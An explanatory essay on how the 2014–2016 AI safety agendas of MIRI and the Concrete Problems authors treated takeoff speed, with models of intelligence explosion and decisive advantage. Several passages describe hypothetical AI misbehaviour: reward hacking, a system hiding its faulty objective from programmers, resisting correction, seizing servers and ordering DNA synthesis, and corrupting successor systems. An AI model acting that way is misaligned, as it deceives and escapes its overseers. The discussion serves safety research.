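# Abrupt or gradual progress: what the AI safety agendas of 2014–2016 assumed, and how the assumptions have held up

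## The agendas and the vocabulary of takeoff

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because its design is faulty or because it pursues goals its builders never intended. Three technical agendas for this work appeared between December 2014 and July 2016. Two came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the third came from a group of machine-learning researchers centred on Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. All three deal with the same basic problem and share some open questions, but they differ on where to start.

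Much of that difference makes most sense in light of a forecast about how AI will improve. The abrupt premise is that the step to dangerous AI will be so sudden that people have little or no room to learn from mistakes on the way. This favours working out the theory beforehand. The incremental premise, which favours experiments on existing systems, is that AI will improve gradually enough for people to learn safety on each generation. Both names are used here for convenience, and neither appears in the agendas.

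### Three documents

On 23 December 2014 MIRI released *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a technical report by two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described six topics, most of them mathematical, that they thought people could study long before anyone knew how to build a machine smarter than a human. One was decision theory, including the question of what counts as the best available action for a program when others can partly predict what it will do. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, lists a supporting paper for each topic. In July 2016 the report, referred to here as the MIRI agenda, was retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from MIRI's second agenda.

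*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published on 21 June 2016, described five problems that researchers could begin experimenting on at once. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own notice, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the same day. The paper dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might fail to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone when it can seldom ask the owner (scalable oversight), or try out a wet mop on an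 electrical socket (unsafe exploration). It might also carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). Olah announced the paper for Google a day later in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative.

MIRI's second agenda followed on 27 July 2016 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, surveyed eight problems that would matter if advanced AI descended from the machine learning of the time. When MIRI (2016) announced the project that May, it cited the success of deep learning. Relatively simple methods built on neural networks were proving powerful and general, so MIRI thought it worth asking what would follow if such methods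 led all the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level reasoning across the board). MIRI split its research time about equally between the new agenda and the old one.

The two camps shared ideas. MIRI thanked Christiano and Yudkowsky for many of the first ideas behind its new programme, and Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions. Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with Christiano for some of their topics. They also judged that their problem of "inductive ambiguity identification" posed the same technical challenge as the robot's trouble on the factory floor. MIRI described the 2014 agenda as starting with the long-term problems that people understood least, and *Concrete Problems* as starting with those that applied best to existing systems.

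Those existing systems were modest, and programs that could write a coherent page of prose were still some years off. Taylor and colleagues listed recent successes: software that captioned images, a learning method that played a wide range of Atari video games well, a program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go, and a model that learned a new visual concept from a single example. Every publication on the list dates from 2015 or 2016, so Soares and Fallenstein wrote before any of them appeared.

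### Alignment, iteration and takeoff

Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply aligned, if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Taylor and colleagues used the word slightly differently, for behaviour that matches the interests of the system's operators. Most people now apply it to AI of any strength. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a working system that seems to meet their standard is not enough, because people also need to know why their confidence in it is justified. MIRI's announcement of the report calls a solid theoretical understanding of this "necessary", while the report itself calls it "important", which is a little weaker.

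Most engineers instead gain confidence by iteration. They build a system, observe how it fails, correct it and try again. For example, when chatbot users find a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request that gets round a model's restrictions, the developer closes the gap in the next version. This method works only if people can notice and survive the failures and have enough time to fix them before a much stronger system is running.

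Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast (or hard) takeoff lasts minutes to months, which is too short for people to test systems, see them fail and correct them. A slow (or soft) takeoff lasts years or decades, and weaker but already transformative systems appear along the way. Neither term refers to how soon AI arrives. Someone might not expect human-level AI until the next century and still think the takeoff will take less than a week.

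Sources define slow and fast takeoff differently. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), says a slow takeoff lasts "months or years" and a fast one days or even hours, so a three-month takeoff is slow by its definition and fast by the one above. The classification also depends on when takeoff is said to begin. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured takeoff from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and expected about three years from there to AI able to do all of them. He estimated another one to twelve months from that point to superintelligence. People usually call this forecast a slow takeoff, but if takeoff begins at human-level AI, most of that one-to-twelve-month range is fast by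 the definition above.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and each gain makes the next one easier or quicker. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) both MIRI agendas cite, thought such an explosion especially likely if a system could acquire more hardware, improve its own software or design new chips. An intelligence explosion is a possible cause of fast takeoff, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. Davidson's model includes this feedback loop and still allows some years between early automation of jobs and the end of human advantage.

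### Measuring a jump

"Sudden" is a hard word to test, so it helps to put a number on it. The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity, a jump above the previous trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes down to one line:

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $y_0$ is the last record and $t_0$ its date, $y_1$ is the new record and $t_1$ its date, and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by 5 points a year and a new system adds 20 points, or four years' worth of progress. If the gain comes immediately after the last record, the discontinuity is four years. If it comes a year later, one year of that progress was expected and the discontinuity is three years. If it comes four years later, there is no discontinuity. In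 a larger example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. That is a hundred years' worth of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years.

The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on which trend is drawn through the earlier points. Suppose a measure stands at 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years and then leaps to 640 in the next. If the trend is exponential, doubling every year, the leap packs three years' growth into one, a discontinuity of two years. If the trend is linear, rising by about 23 units a year, the leap of 560 units packs about 24 years' growth into one, a discontinuity of 23 years. AI Impacts settles such cases by judgment and leans towards the exponential reading when the data are ambiguous. The same problem arises with world economic output. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will AI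 undergo discontinuous progress*, points out that ten thousand years of output fit a single hyperbola, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The industrial revolution fits that curve and so is not a discontinuity, though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay calls such trends "continuous, but fast".

AI Impacts reports only discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, and it classes those of a hundred years or more as large. It would not report a four-year jump. That threshold may be too high for safety purposes, because a single release that brought four years' progress could easily leave people unprepared if they had planned on having those four years.

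### Four questions that people run together

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later published an influential essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018). It opened with a choice between what he called fast takeoff, a breakthrough inside a small group, and slow takeoff, a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm. This contrast combines three questions: whether progress jumps off its trend, how fast it goes, and whether one project pulls ahead of the rest. A fourth question is whether people can correct a first serious failure. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

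Computer chess had a jump without any takeoff. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program on a long-running Swedish list climbed steadily from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when it rose by four years' worth of progress at once. The jump was not entirely one developer's work, since a strong new program entered the list just as the testers brought in faster computers, and the average program gained 120 points at about that time.

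Fast progress without a jump matters most for the two premises. Alexander compares it to Mount Everest, where every point on the face is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. If a laboratory needs eighteen months to notice a dangerous flaw, understand it and train a replacement without it, then Davidson's three years leave time to do this twice before AI can do every job. AI ability could rise without a break throughout those years.

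A project can also pull ahead while progress stays on trend. If more computing power reliably produces more ability, as CeSIA notes, an organisation that gets far enough ahead in acquiring it may be able to keep its lead without any surprising discovery. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a slow takeoff could still produce one. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he then reported that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and offered a revised version. A smooth trend does not settle whether he is right, because the dispute is about how leads grow.

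Whether people can undo a failure depends on the pace of progress, what the system controls, and what it does after something goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues noted that a speech system that only offers a recommendation can do limited harm, while a system that runs an industrial process can do harm that people may be unable to correct. Taylor and colleagues considered a learning system that has a faulty objective and can represent facts about its programmers' beliefs. Repairing the fault would stop the system from pursuing its current objective, so it has an incentive to hide the fault from them. Even if progress toward that system took thirty years, people might not see the failure in time. Its first run would be a first critical try, which is the first time people run an AI able to cause irreversible catastrophe, when they cannot correct a failure afterwards.

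*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows that someone could expect a continuous takeoff and yet a sharp break in how general AI systems are, but finds that expectations about the two are strongly correlated. It attributes this to deep-seated habits of thought, based more on how people do mathematics than on particular observations. That may well explain why people's answers correlate, but it doesn't justify applying evidence about one question to another. The abrupt premise is fundamentally a claim about correction, and the prospect of a jump or a very fast takeoff is only one argument for it. A smooth curve of test scores therefore counts against that argument but not the others.

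## What the agendas say, and leave unsaid, about pace

Neither the MIRI agenda nor *Concrete Problems* gives a takeoff speed. Both explain why certain research should start now, and most of the evidence about the pace their authors had in mind is in those explanations. Some of that evidence is explicit, and some requires a fair amount of interpretation.

### Theory first, on any date

The line in the MIRI agenda that looks most like a remark on pace is really about dates. Soares and Fallenstein expected their problems to matter whether practical smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. That concerns the wait for such systems and leaves the length of the takeoff open.

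Soares and Fallenstein were much firmer about the need for theory. They noted that theory has sometimes preceded application and sometimes followed it, but in safety-critical work they thought it "crucial that the theory come first", because testing is not enough. They illustrated this with an experiment from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. No amount of testing on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would have exposed this behavior, because there would have been no radio signals to pick up.

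This argument applies whether AI progress is fast or slow. It also allows for iteration, since an engineer who wanted an oscillator and got a radio can change the set-up and try again. To conclude that theory should come first, Soares and Fallenstein also had to claim that people may be unable to correct the failure. They made this claim, which concerns control rather than speed, when they discussed how to design systems that tolerate human error. Programmers correct an existing AI system by shutting it down and editing its code, but a system on its way to superintelligence could acquire hardware, alter its own software or create other agents, which would leave the programmers with "only dubious control".

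The agenda comes closest to a claim about speed when it discusses how a system can reason about successors smarter than itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably not specify a superintelligence directly, but would build a generally intelligent system that then created or became one. If that system were a seed AI, designed to reach superintelligence by improving itself, they wrote that the result would depend "entirely upon the correctness of the original agent's reasoning" about its modifications. "Entirely" leaves no role for engineers who inspect the second version, dislike it and go back to the first. The word would be too strong if self-improvement took ten years and people examined every version. The natural reading is that the process would be too fast or too opaque for people to step in, but Soares and Fallenstein did not say which.

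Other passages leave more room for correction. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that "mistakes in the initial version are inevitable", and asked how to design an agent that would cooperate while its programmers improved it. They also did not require the whole theory in advance, because people could delegate some of the work to early smarter-than-human systems if they could trust the research those systems produced. Delegation presupposes a period in which machines do better research than humans and humans still decide what to do with it. That period might be short, since the machines would be doing the work.

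Soares and Fallenstein cited Good and Bostrom on the intelligence explosion and concluded that machines may do much of the later work, so humans should concentrate on the research they cannot safely hand over. Their example was corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, since an agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to research it. They could easily have argued here that an explosion would leave people no time, but they did not.

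### What changed in the revision

MIRI (2015) reported on 2 August that it had rewritten the first and last sections of the agenda, and that a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity*, would include the new version with minor changes. Soares and Fallenstein worded several passages about pace differently in the text now titled *Agent Foundations*.

| Subject | December 2014 | Revised text |
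|---|---|---|
| What may come before a theory of alignment | Understanding "sufficient to spark an intelligence explosion" | The ability to design "generally intelligent AI systems" |
| Why that is dangerous | Teams may have incentives to cut corners or take risks | Powerful systems may exist "long before" the tools to use them safely |
| Good and Bostrom on the explosion | Main text | Footnote |
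| Where mistakes are inevitable | "The initial version" | "Early AI systems" |
| What must come first | "The theory" | "Certain theoretical insights" |
| Why start now | The alternative is to find all the theory "at the last minute" | Failing to prepare is riskier than doing work that proves irrelevant |

The first two rows matter most. In the 2014 wording, the bad scenario ends in an explosion that developers might be unable to stop or even follow. In the revised wording, it ends with powerful AI that nobody knows how to use safely, a situation that could last for years, so the danger no longer requires a fast takeoff. The revision also describes a more gradual run-up. Soares and Fallenstein now wrote of "forerunners of the target AI system", and of new chances to outsource research as algorithms come to rival humans at scientific inference and planning.

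The revision may reflect a change of forecast, but nothing in the new wording requires one. The revised text keeps the argument that testing is insufficient, the warning about dubious control, and the aim that theoretical understanding should come first. It also keeps the sentence containing "entirely". In 2014 that sentence mistakenly described a system attaining "self-modification through superintelligence". The revision puts the two terms in the right order, so someone reread the sentence closely and kept its claim. The phrase "certain theoretical insights" may only be a clarification, since the 2014 text already allowed people to delegate part of the theory. The case for the research had never needed an intelligence explosion, and the revision probably leaves it out because a version meant for an academic anthology was better off without one.

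### Soares on speed, July 2015

In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a question-and-answer thread of June 2015, Soares said he had become MIRI's executive director the previous week. In late July he published two posts directly relevant to the institute's assumptions.

*MIRI's Approach*, the post of 27 July, contains the plainest disclaimer. Soares wrote that MIRI did not "make strong claims about exactly how quickly" it expected AI systems to attain superintelligence. "How quickly" could mean how soon superintelligence arrives or how long a system takes to get there from human level. On either reading, Soares declined to commit MIRI to a firm forecast, though "strong" and "exactly" leave room for a loose one.

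In the same post, Soares wrote that for a superintelligent agent "trial and error alone won't cut it". He granted that trial and error had produced many useful applications of deep learning, even though researchers had little theory of why the networks worked so well. But with a superintelligent agent, he said, people would want unusually high confidence in its safety before testing it online. He called extensive testing essential but not sufficient, and again used Bird and Layzell's radio to show why. His reasons for rejecting reliance on trial and error were surprise and high stakes, so he didn't need to forecast the pace of progress.

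He also stayed out of forecasting because, he argued, humanity has been poor at predicting long-term technological trends but reasonably good at laying theoretical foundations decades ahead. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before there were computers. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, and Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years later. MIRI therefore looked for problems whose solutions would be useful however long smarter-than-human AI took. The chess example is better evidence for the value of early theory than for doing without iteration. Programmers spent much of those 46 years building chess programs that lost, which they could do without harming anyone.

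Three days earlier, in MIRI's *Four Background Claims*, Soares had set out the premises behind the institute's mission: general intelligence exists, machines could have far more of it than humans, such machines would shape the future, and they would not be beneficial by default. None of these premises concerns takeoff speed. He wrote that MIRI's researchers tended to lack strong beliefs about when human-equivalent AI would arrive, though he thought it likely within a century. He cited the rapid evolution of human intelligence as evidence that engineers could build general intelligence, but did not use it to estimate how fast a machine would improve.

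Soares does mention speed in support of the third claim. He wrote that a machine that did science faster or better than people "could quickly gain" a lead over humanity in technology or strategy, and that the lead might belong to the machine or to the people who ran it. He thought this especially likely if the machine could manipulate people, obtain hardware, copy itself or improve its own software. He did not specify how quickly this could happen. He called the possibility of a decisive advantage the most uncertain of his claims, but still answered it with "a clear 'yes'". Together, the two posts suggest that MIRI's leadership expected the balance of power to change rapidly once machines surpassed people at science, but did not want MIRI's research to depend on how rapidly.

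### *Concrete Problems* on growth and correction

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" opens with the "rapid progress" in AI over the preceding few years, but the body of the paper doesn't discuss takeoff or an intelligence explosion. Amodei and colleagues left these out deliberately, arguing that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios such as a superintelligence with a faulty objective.

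The framing of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reflects the incremental premise. The paper focuses on problems "ready for experimentation today" and predicts that the same basic challenges will become more important as AI grows more capable and takes on weightier roles in society. Together these suggest a difficulty that people can study while it is small and that will still be recognisable when it is large. But the prediction doesn't specify how fast AI will progress. It would also hold if AI went from office robots to superintelligence in a month.

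Amodei and colleagues then named three trends that increased the need for safety work: the growing promise of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards), the move to more complex agents and environments, and the move to greater autonomy. All three were under way in 2016 and are matters of degree, unlike the threshold at which a seed AI starts to redesign itself. Someone who expected the main danger to come from crossing such a threshold would probably have listed it.

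The experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed are the best evidence of the pace they assumed, because they progress in stages from easy tasks to harder ones. To study learning from scarce feedback, they suggested starting with a simple control task, such as balancing a pole, where the system sees its reward in only 10% of attempts. Atari games would come next, and then perhaps a real-world task such as robot locomotion, with a human supplying the rewards. The experiments on side effects would start with a simulated agent that moves a block past vases, then go on to real environments and eventually to new applications. This programme needs enough time to complete the stages, and the early stages need to teach researchers something about the later ones. The paper does not argue for either condition.

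"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does mention iteration, in its discussion of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues wrote that in the simple systems of 2016 such problems might not arise, or people could correct them without much harm during "an iterative development process". For example, a company whose advertising system gets into a bad feedback loop loses some revenue and replaces the system. But they added that the problem might become more severe with more complicated rewards and with agents that act over longer periods. They also proposed tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that reveal a cheating system when it exploits them, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through them. So although their agenda depends on iteration the most, they had doubts about whether it would always work.

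Near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues compared their approach with MIRI's, which they described as more philosophical and less concerned with applications to modern machine learning. They expected their own to be "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. Soares made a very similar claim for MIRI's problems, so both groups presented their research as likely to be useful however the future turned out. Amodei and colleagues called small accidents a very concrete threat and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge".

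### A survey that treated pace as an open question

At least one research agenda of the period covered takeoff. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, issued research priorities for AI in 2015. A longer document linked to them, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, has a section on forecasting takeoff and describes it as important but difficult to predict. The section proposes comparisons with the evolution of early human brains and with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Its questions include how much self-improvement a given amount of intelligence or computation could produce, and how much warning people would have before general AI. One passage links speed to competition, since a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several projects go through it at the same time.

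The survey contains passages that fit each premise. Its introduction refers to a broad consensus that AI research is "progressing steadily", though that describes research at the time, not a future takeoff. Later it quotes a panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened in 2008–09. The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but wanted more research on how complex systems might behave unexpectedly.

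It also reports an argument for putting theory first that does not mention speed. On this view, the problem of controlling AI undergoes a "context change" when general AI passes from below human level to above it, so experiments on the weaker systems cannot show by themselves that a method will work on the stronger ones. Researchers should first build deductive arguments that apply both below and above human level and that evidence could refute, and only then test the methods by experiment. This explains more clearly than anything in the MIRI agenda why a slow takeoff might not help. People could experiment for twenty years on systems below human level and still lack the evidence they needed.

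### How much is on the page

The premise of abrupt progress is partly explicit. Soares and Fallenstein stated its claims about correction: testing will miss things, a smarter-than-human system may resist repair, and people should have the theory before they build one. Readers have to infer the speed from the word "entirely", the explosion in the 2014 text and Soares's "quickly". The inference is reasonable, because the demand for theory first is harder to defend without a fast takeoff. If systems slightly smarter than humans ran in laboratories for ten years before anything stronger existed, researchers could study real cases of deception and resistance to shutdown. They would then need some further reason, such as the context change, to insist on having the theory before building the first such system.

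The premise that progress would be incremental is almost entirely inferred. Amodei and colleagues wrote that their problems were testable and would grow, but not that they would grow slowly enough for researchers to keep up. Christiano's explicit case for a slow takeoff came two years later and under his name alone, so it is weak evidence of what all six co-authors believed in 2016. The paper also didn't need to settle the question. Even if takeoff lasted only a week, robots would still cause accidents such as breaking vases in the years before it, and research on preventing them would be worth doing. A takeoff that fast would undermine only the claim that the research would be useful in the long term.

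## The case for an abrupt transition

The MIRI agenda cited I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom on the intelligence explosion without setting out their argument. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

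That doesn't follow as it stands, because each new machine might be a smaller improvement than the last, or take longer to design, and the process would then peter out. People who expect an abrupt transition need a reason to think this won't happen. The best-developed reasons come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote MIRI's second agenda, and from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

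Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned Good's claim into a question about investment. An AI can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or to get faster or more plentiful hardware. This makes it more intelligent, and it can use the added intelligence to improve itself again. Yudkowsky called the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asked whether they would be large enough to keep it going.

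He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. (Yudkowsky had already used the example in a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk".) In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, and Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. The level doubled this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. The neutrons that emerge at once gave a k of 0.9946. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

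The speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes, as well as on the return from each cycle. A difference of less than 1% in k separated a manageable reaction from a disaster, and Fermi avoided the disaster because he had calculated the threshold beforehand. Yudkowsky wrote that he intended no argument by analogy, but it is hard to read the story without drawing one. He also pointed out that AI would be harder to control in one respect, because it could resist control and uranium cannot.

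The rate of progress may not reveal the threshold either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a modern counterpart of k, a number that exceeds 1 when the feedback loop amplifies small gains in research ability. According to the paper, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has crossed that threshold. A field can advance quickly because its baseline rate of research is high, even if the loop contributes little.

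Yudkowsky sketched what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power and reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. If k is just above 1, AI becomes one more contributor to the world economy and gradually speeds up its growth. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject. If k is far above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is an intelligence explosion.

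Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion was human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*. If improving brains had steeply diminishing returns, each step toward modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky considered extremely inefficient, made this progress with fairly steady pressure, whereas the pressure in a self-improving AI would rise with every improvement. He inferred that such an AI would either get stuck early or start improving very fast, with only a narrow range of possibilities in between.

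The fossil record covers only how intelligence evolved up to human level, so it can't show how hard further improvement is. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had given a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just after human level. He also thought humans were visibly far from the best possible design, since most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a fair reply to someone who expects a sudden barrier at exactly human level, but it has less force against someone who expects improvement to get gradually harder.

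Yudkowsky expected an AI to favour investments with quick returns over those with larger but slower ones. A return of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, far more than a single investment that returns a hundredfold in the same time. Changes to software bring returns quickly, rented servers nearly as quickly, and new chip factories slowly, so his scenario does not rely on new factories. He did not commit to a duration, allowing "months or years", or days, or seconds between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument about returns and still expect a slow takeoff.

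### Bostrom's equation and the time left for testing

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), states it in this form before attacking it:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system contributes to its own design, optimization power grows with the system's intelligence, and whether the transition is abrupt depends on how recalcitrance changes.

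A simple equation brings this out. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and let

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.1\, I^{a}$$

The exponent a combines both parts of the fraction. Suppose optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, a is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, a is 0.5, and if it falls with the square root of I, a is 1.5. The time needed to go from $I_1$ to $I_2$ is

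$$t = \frac{10}{1-a}\left(I_2^{\,1-a} - I_1^{\,1-a}\right)$$

or $10\ln(I_2/I_1)$ when a is exactly 1. Each row below is a tenfold gain, with the time it takes.

| Rise in I | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 43 | 23 | 14 |
| 10 to 100 | 137 | 23 | 4.3 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 432 | 23 | 1.4 |

Suppose the time unit is a month, and developers need six months to notice a serious fault, understand it and train a replacement. Between 10 and 100, they can do this 22 times if a is 0.5, three times if a is 1, and not even once if a is 1.5. The last case is so awkward because they would have completed two full rounds between 1 and 10, and would have reason from that experience to think the method works.

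Using a month as the unit of time is an assumption, though. If the unit were a year, 4.3 units would leave time for eight rounds. The exponent determines whether each tenfold gain comes sooner than the last, and the constant 0.1 determines how long any of them takes. High returns on reinvestment therefore don't establish a fast takeoff without a separate estimate of the timescale.

Bostrom did supply one. He imagined a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months while people put in a roughly constant effort, which he considered roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with progress in software. If constant effort produces gains in proportion to what is already there, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Now let the system add its own effort, equal at the start to everyone else's and growing with I. The equation becomes

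$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\, I\,(1+I)$$

with time in months. Intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold just before month 18, and goes to infinity at month 18. A period that used to bring one doubling now brings infinitely many.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) is probably right to doubt that anyone in the field expects the predicted infinity to occur. He treats it as a sign that some other process must take over first. A model of this kind can fail as it approaches infinity and still be right about a very large rise before that.

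### Other reasons to expect a jump

Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. People who expect an abrupt transition conclude that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in power. Human cortex has about four times the volume of chimpanzee cortex, and human prefrontal cortex about six times, but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. He concluded from brain size only that evolution did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware to get from *Australopithecus* to humans. He also discussed a rival explanation, that humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge. If that explains most of the gap, the gap is poor evidence that the next improvement in intelligence will bring another of the same size.

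Spare hardware is another possible cause. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in their 2012 survey "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", called it a "computing overhang". If software is the last missing piece, then by the time someone develops it there may already be enough computers to run the new AI very fast or in many copies. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI buys or steals time on other people's servers. The argument depends on the first dangerous AI needing little computing power. If it already needs most of what its developers can get, little is left for it to expand into.

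A single insight might also produce a lot of progress at once. Bostrom suggested that one clever piece of software could take AI to superintelligence in a single leap, and Yudkowsky suggested that a breakthrough might let an AI understand and redesign much more of its own thinking. Thorstad replies that there is no evidence for these possibilities, which seems right for the single leap. An insight or spare hardware could cause a discontinuity without a feedback loop, even if returns on reinvestment were poor.

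### From a fast takeoff to solving alignment first

A fast takeoff does not by itself mean that people must solve alignment in advance. If the AI were harmless, or if people could switch it off afterwards, they could learn from the experience however fast the takeoff was. The argument for solving alignment in advance therefore needs several further assumptions, not all of them about speed.

| Step | Reason for believing it | Does it need a fast takeoff? |
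|---|---|---|
| AI becomes powerful before people can correct its faults | A round of testing and retraining takes longer than the rise in ability | Yes, unless the faults stay hidden |
| A misaligned AI resists correction | Almost any goal is harder to reach once someone has replaced it | No |
| The failure is irreversible | The AI ends up stronger than anyone who might stop it | Partly, because speed helps it to pull ahead |
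| Weaker AI teaches people too little | There is no time to study it, or it differs in kind from stronger AI | Only for the first of these reasons |

The argument in the first row matters most. In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI improves its own software, gets hold of more servers, and becomes able to predict the structure of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that can deliver in 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Part of this has dated, because AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 and no molecular factories followed. But these details don't affect his general claim that strategies relying on people to react to AI and restrain it will probably fail in the long run if AI grows quickly by human standards.

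Taylor and colleagues' learning system has an incentive to hide its faulty objective. This is one case of resistance to correction, and it could arise whether progress is abrupt or gradual. Yudkowsky gave the general reason in two other theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and the second is that most goals give an agent reason to acquire resources and keep its goal intact. This reasoning applies only if the AI understands its situation and can act on that understanding.

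The argument that AI could do irreversible harm depends only partly on the speed of the transition. Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, and he thought one or the other highly likely. At those speeds, he argued, a single project would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its AI could become the only decision-maker at the global level. He acknowledged that a slower takeoff gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. Thorstad adds that anyone who argues for catastrophe without rapid growth must explain how an AI with less extreme powers could do permanent harm to humanity, and why people should work on the problem now instead of leaving it to better-informed successors. But Ord points out that an unaligned AI working on its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them, and could do so at any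 pace if nobody noticed. Later writers have developed such arguments much further.

Someone who accepts every row could still favor holding AI back to a speed at which people can correct it, rather than solving alignment first. Yudkowsky set aside the possibility of a monitoring regime to study the growth question by itself, and thought that an AI that preferred not to improve at full speed was possible but hard to specify. Ord lists monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses among the possible responses. Such a limit would let people iterate again even if a fast takeoff were technically possible, provided that everyone able to start one obeyed the limit.

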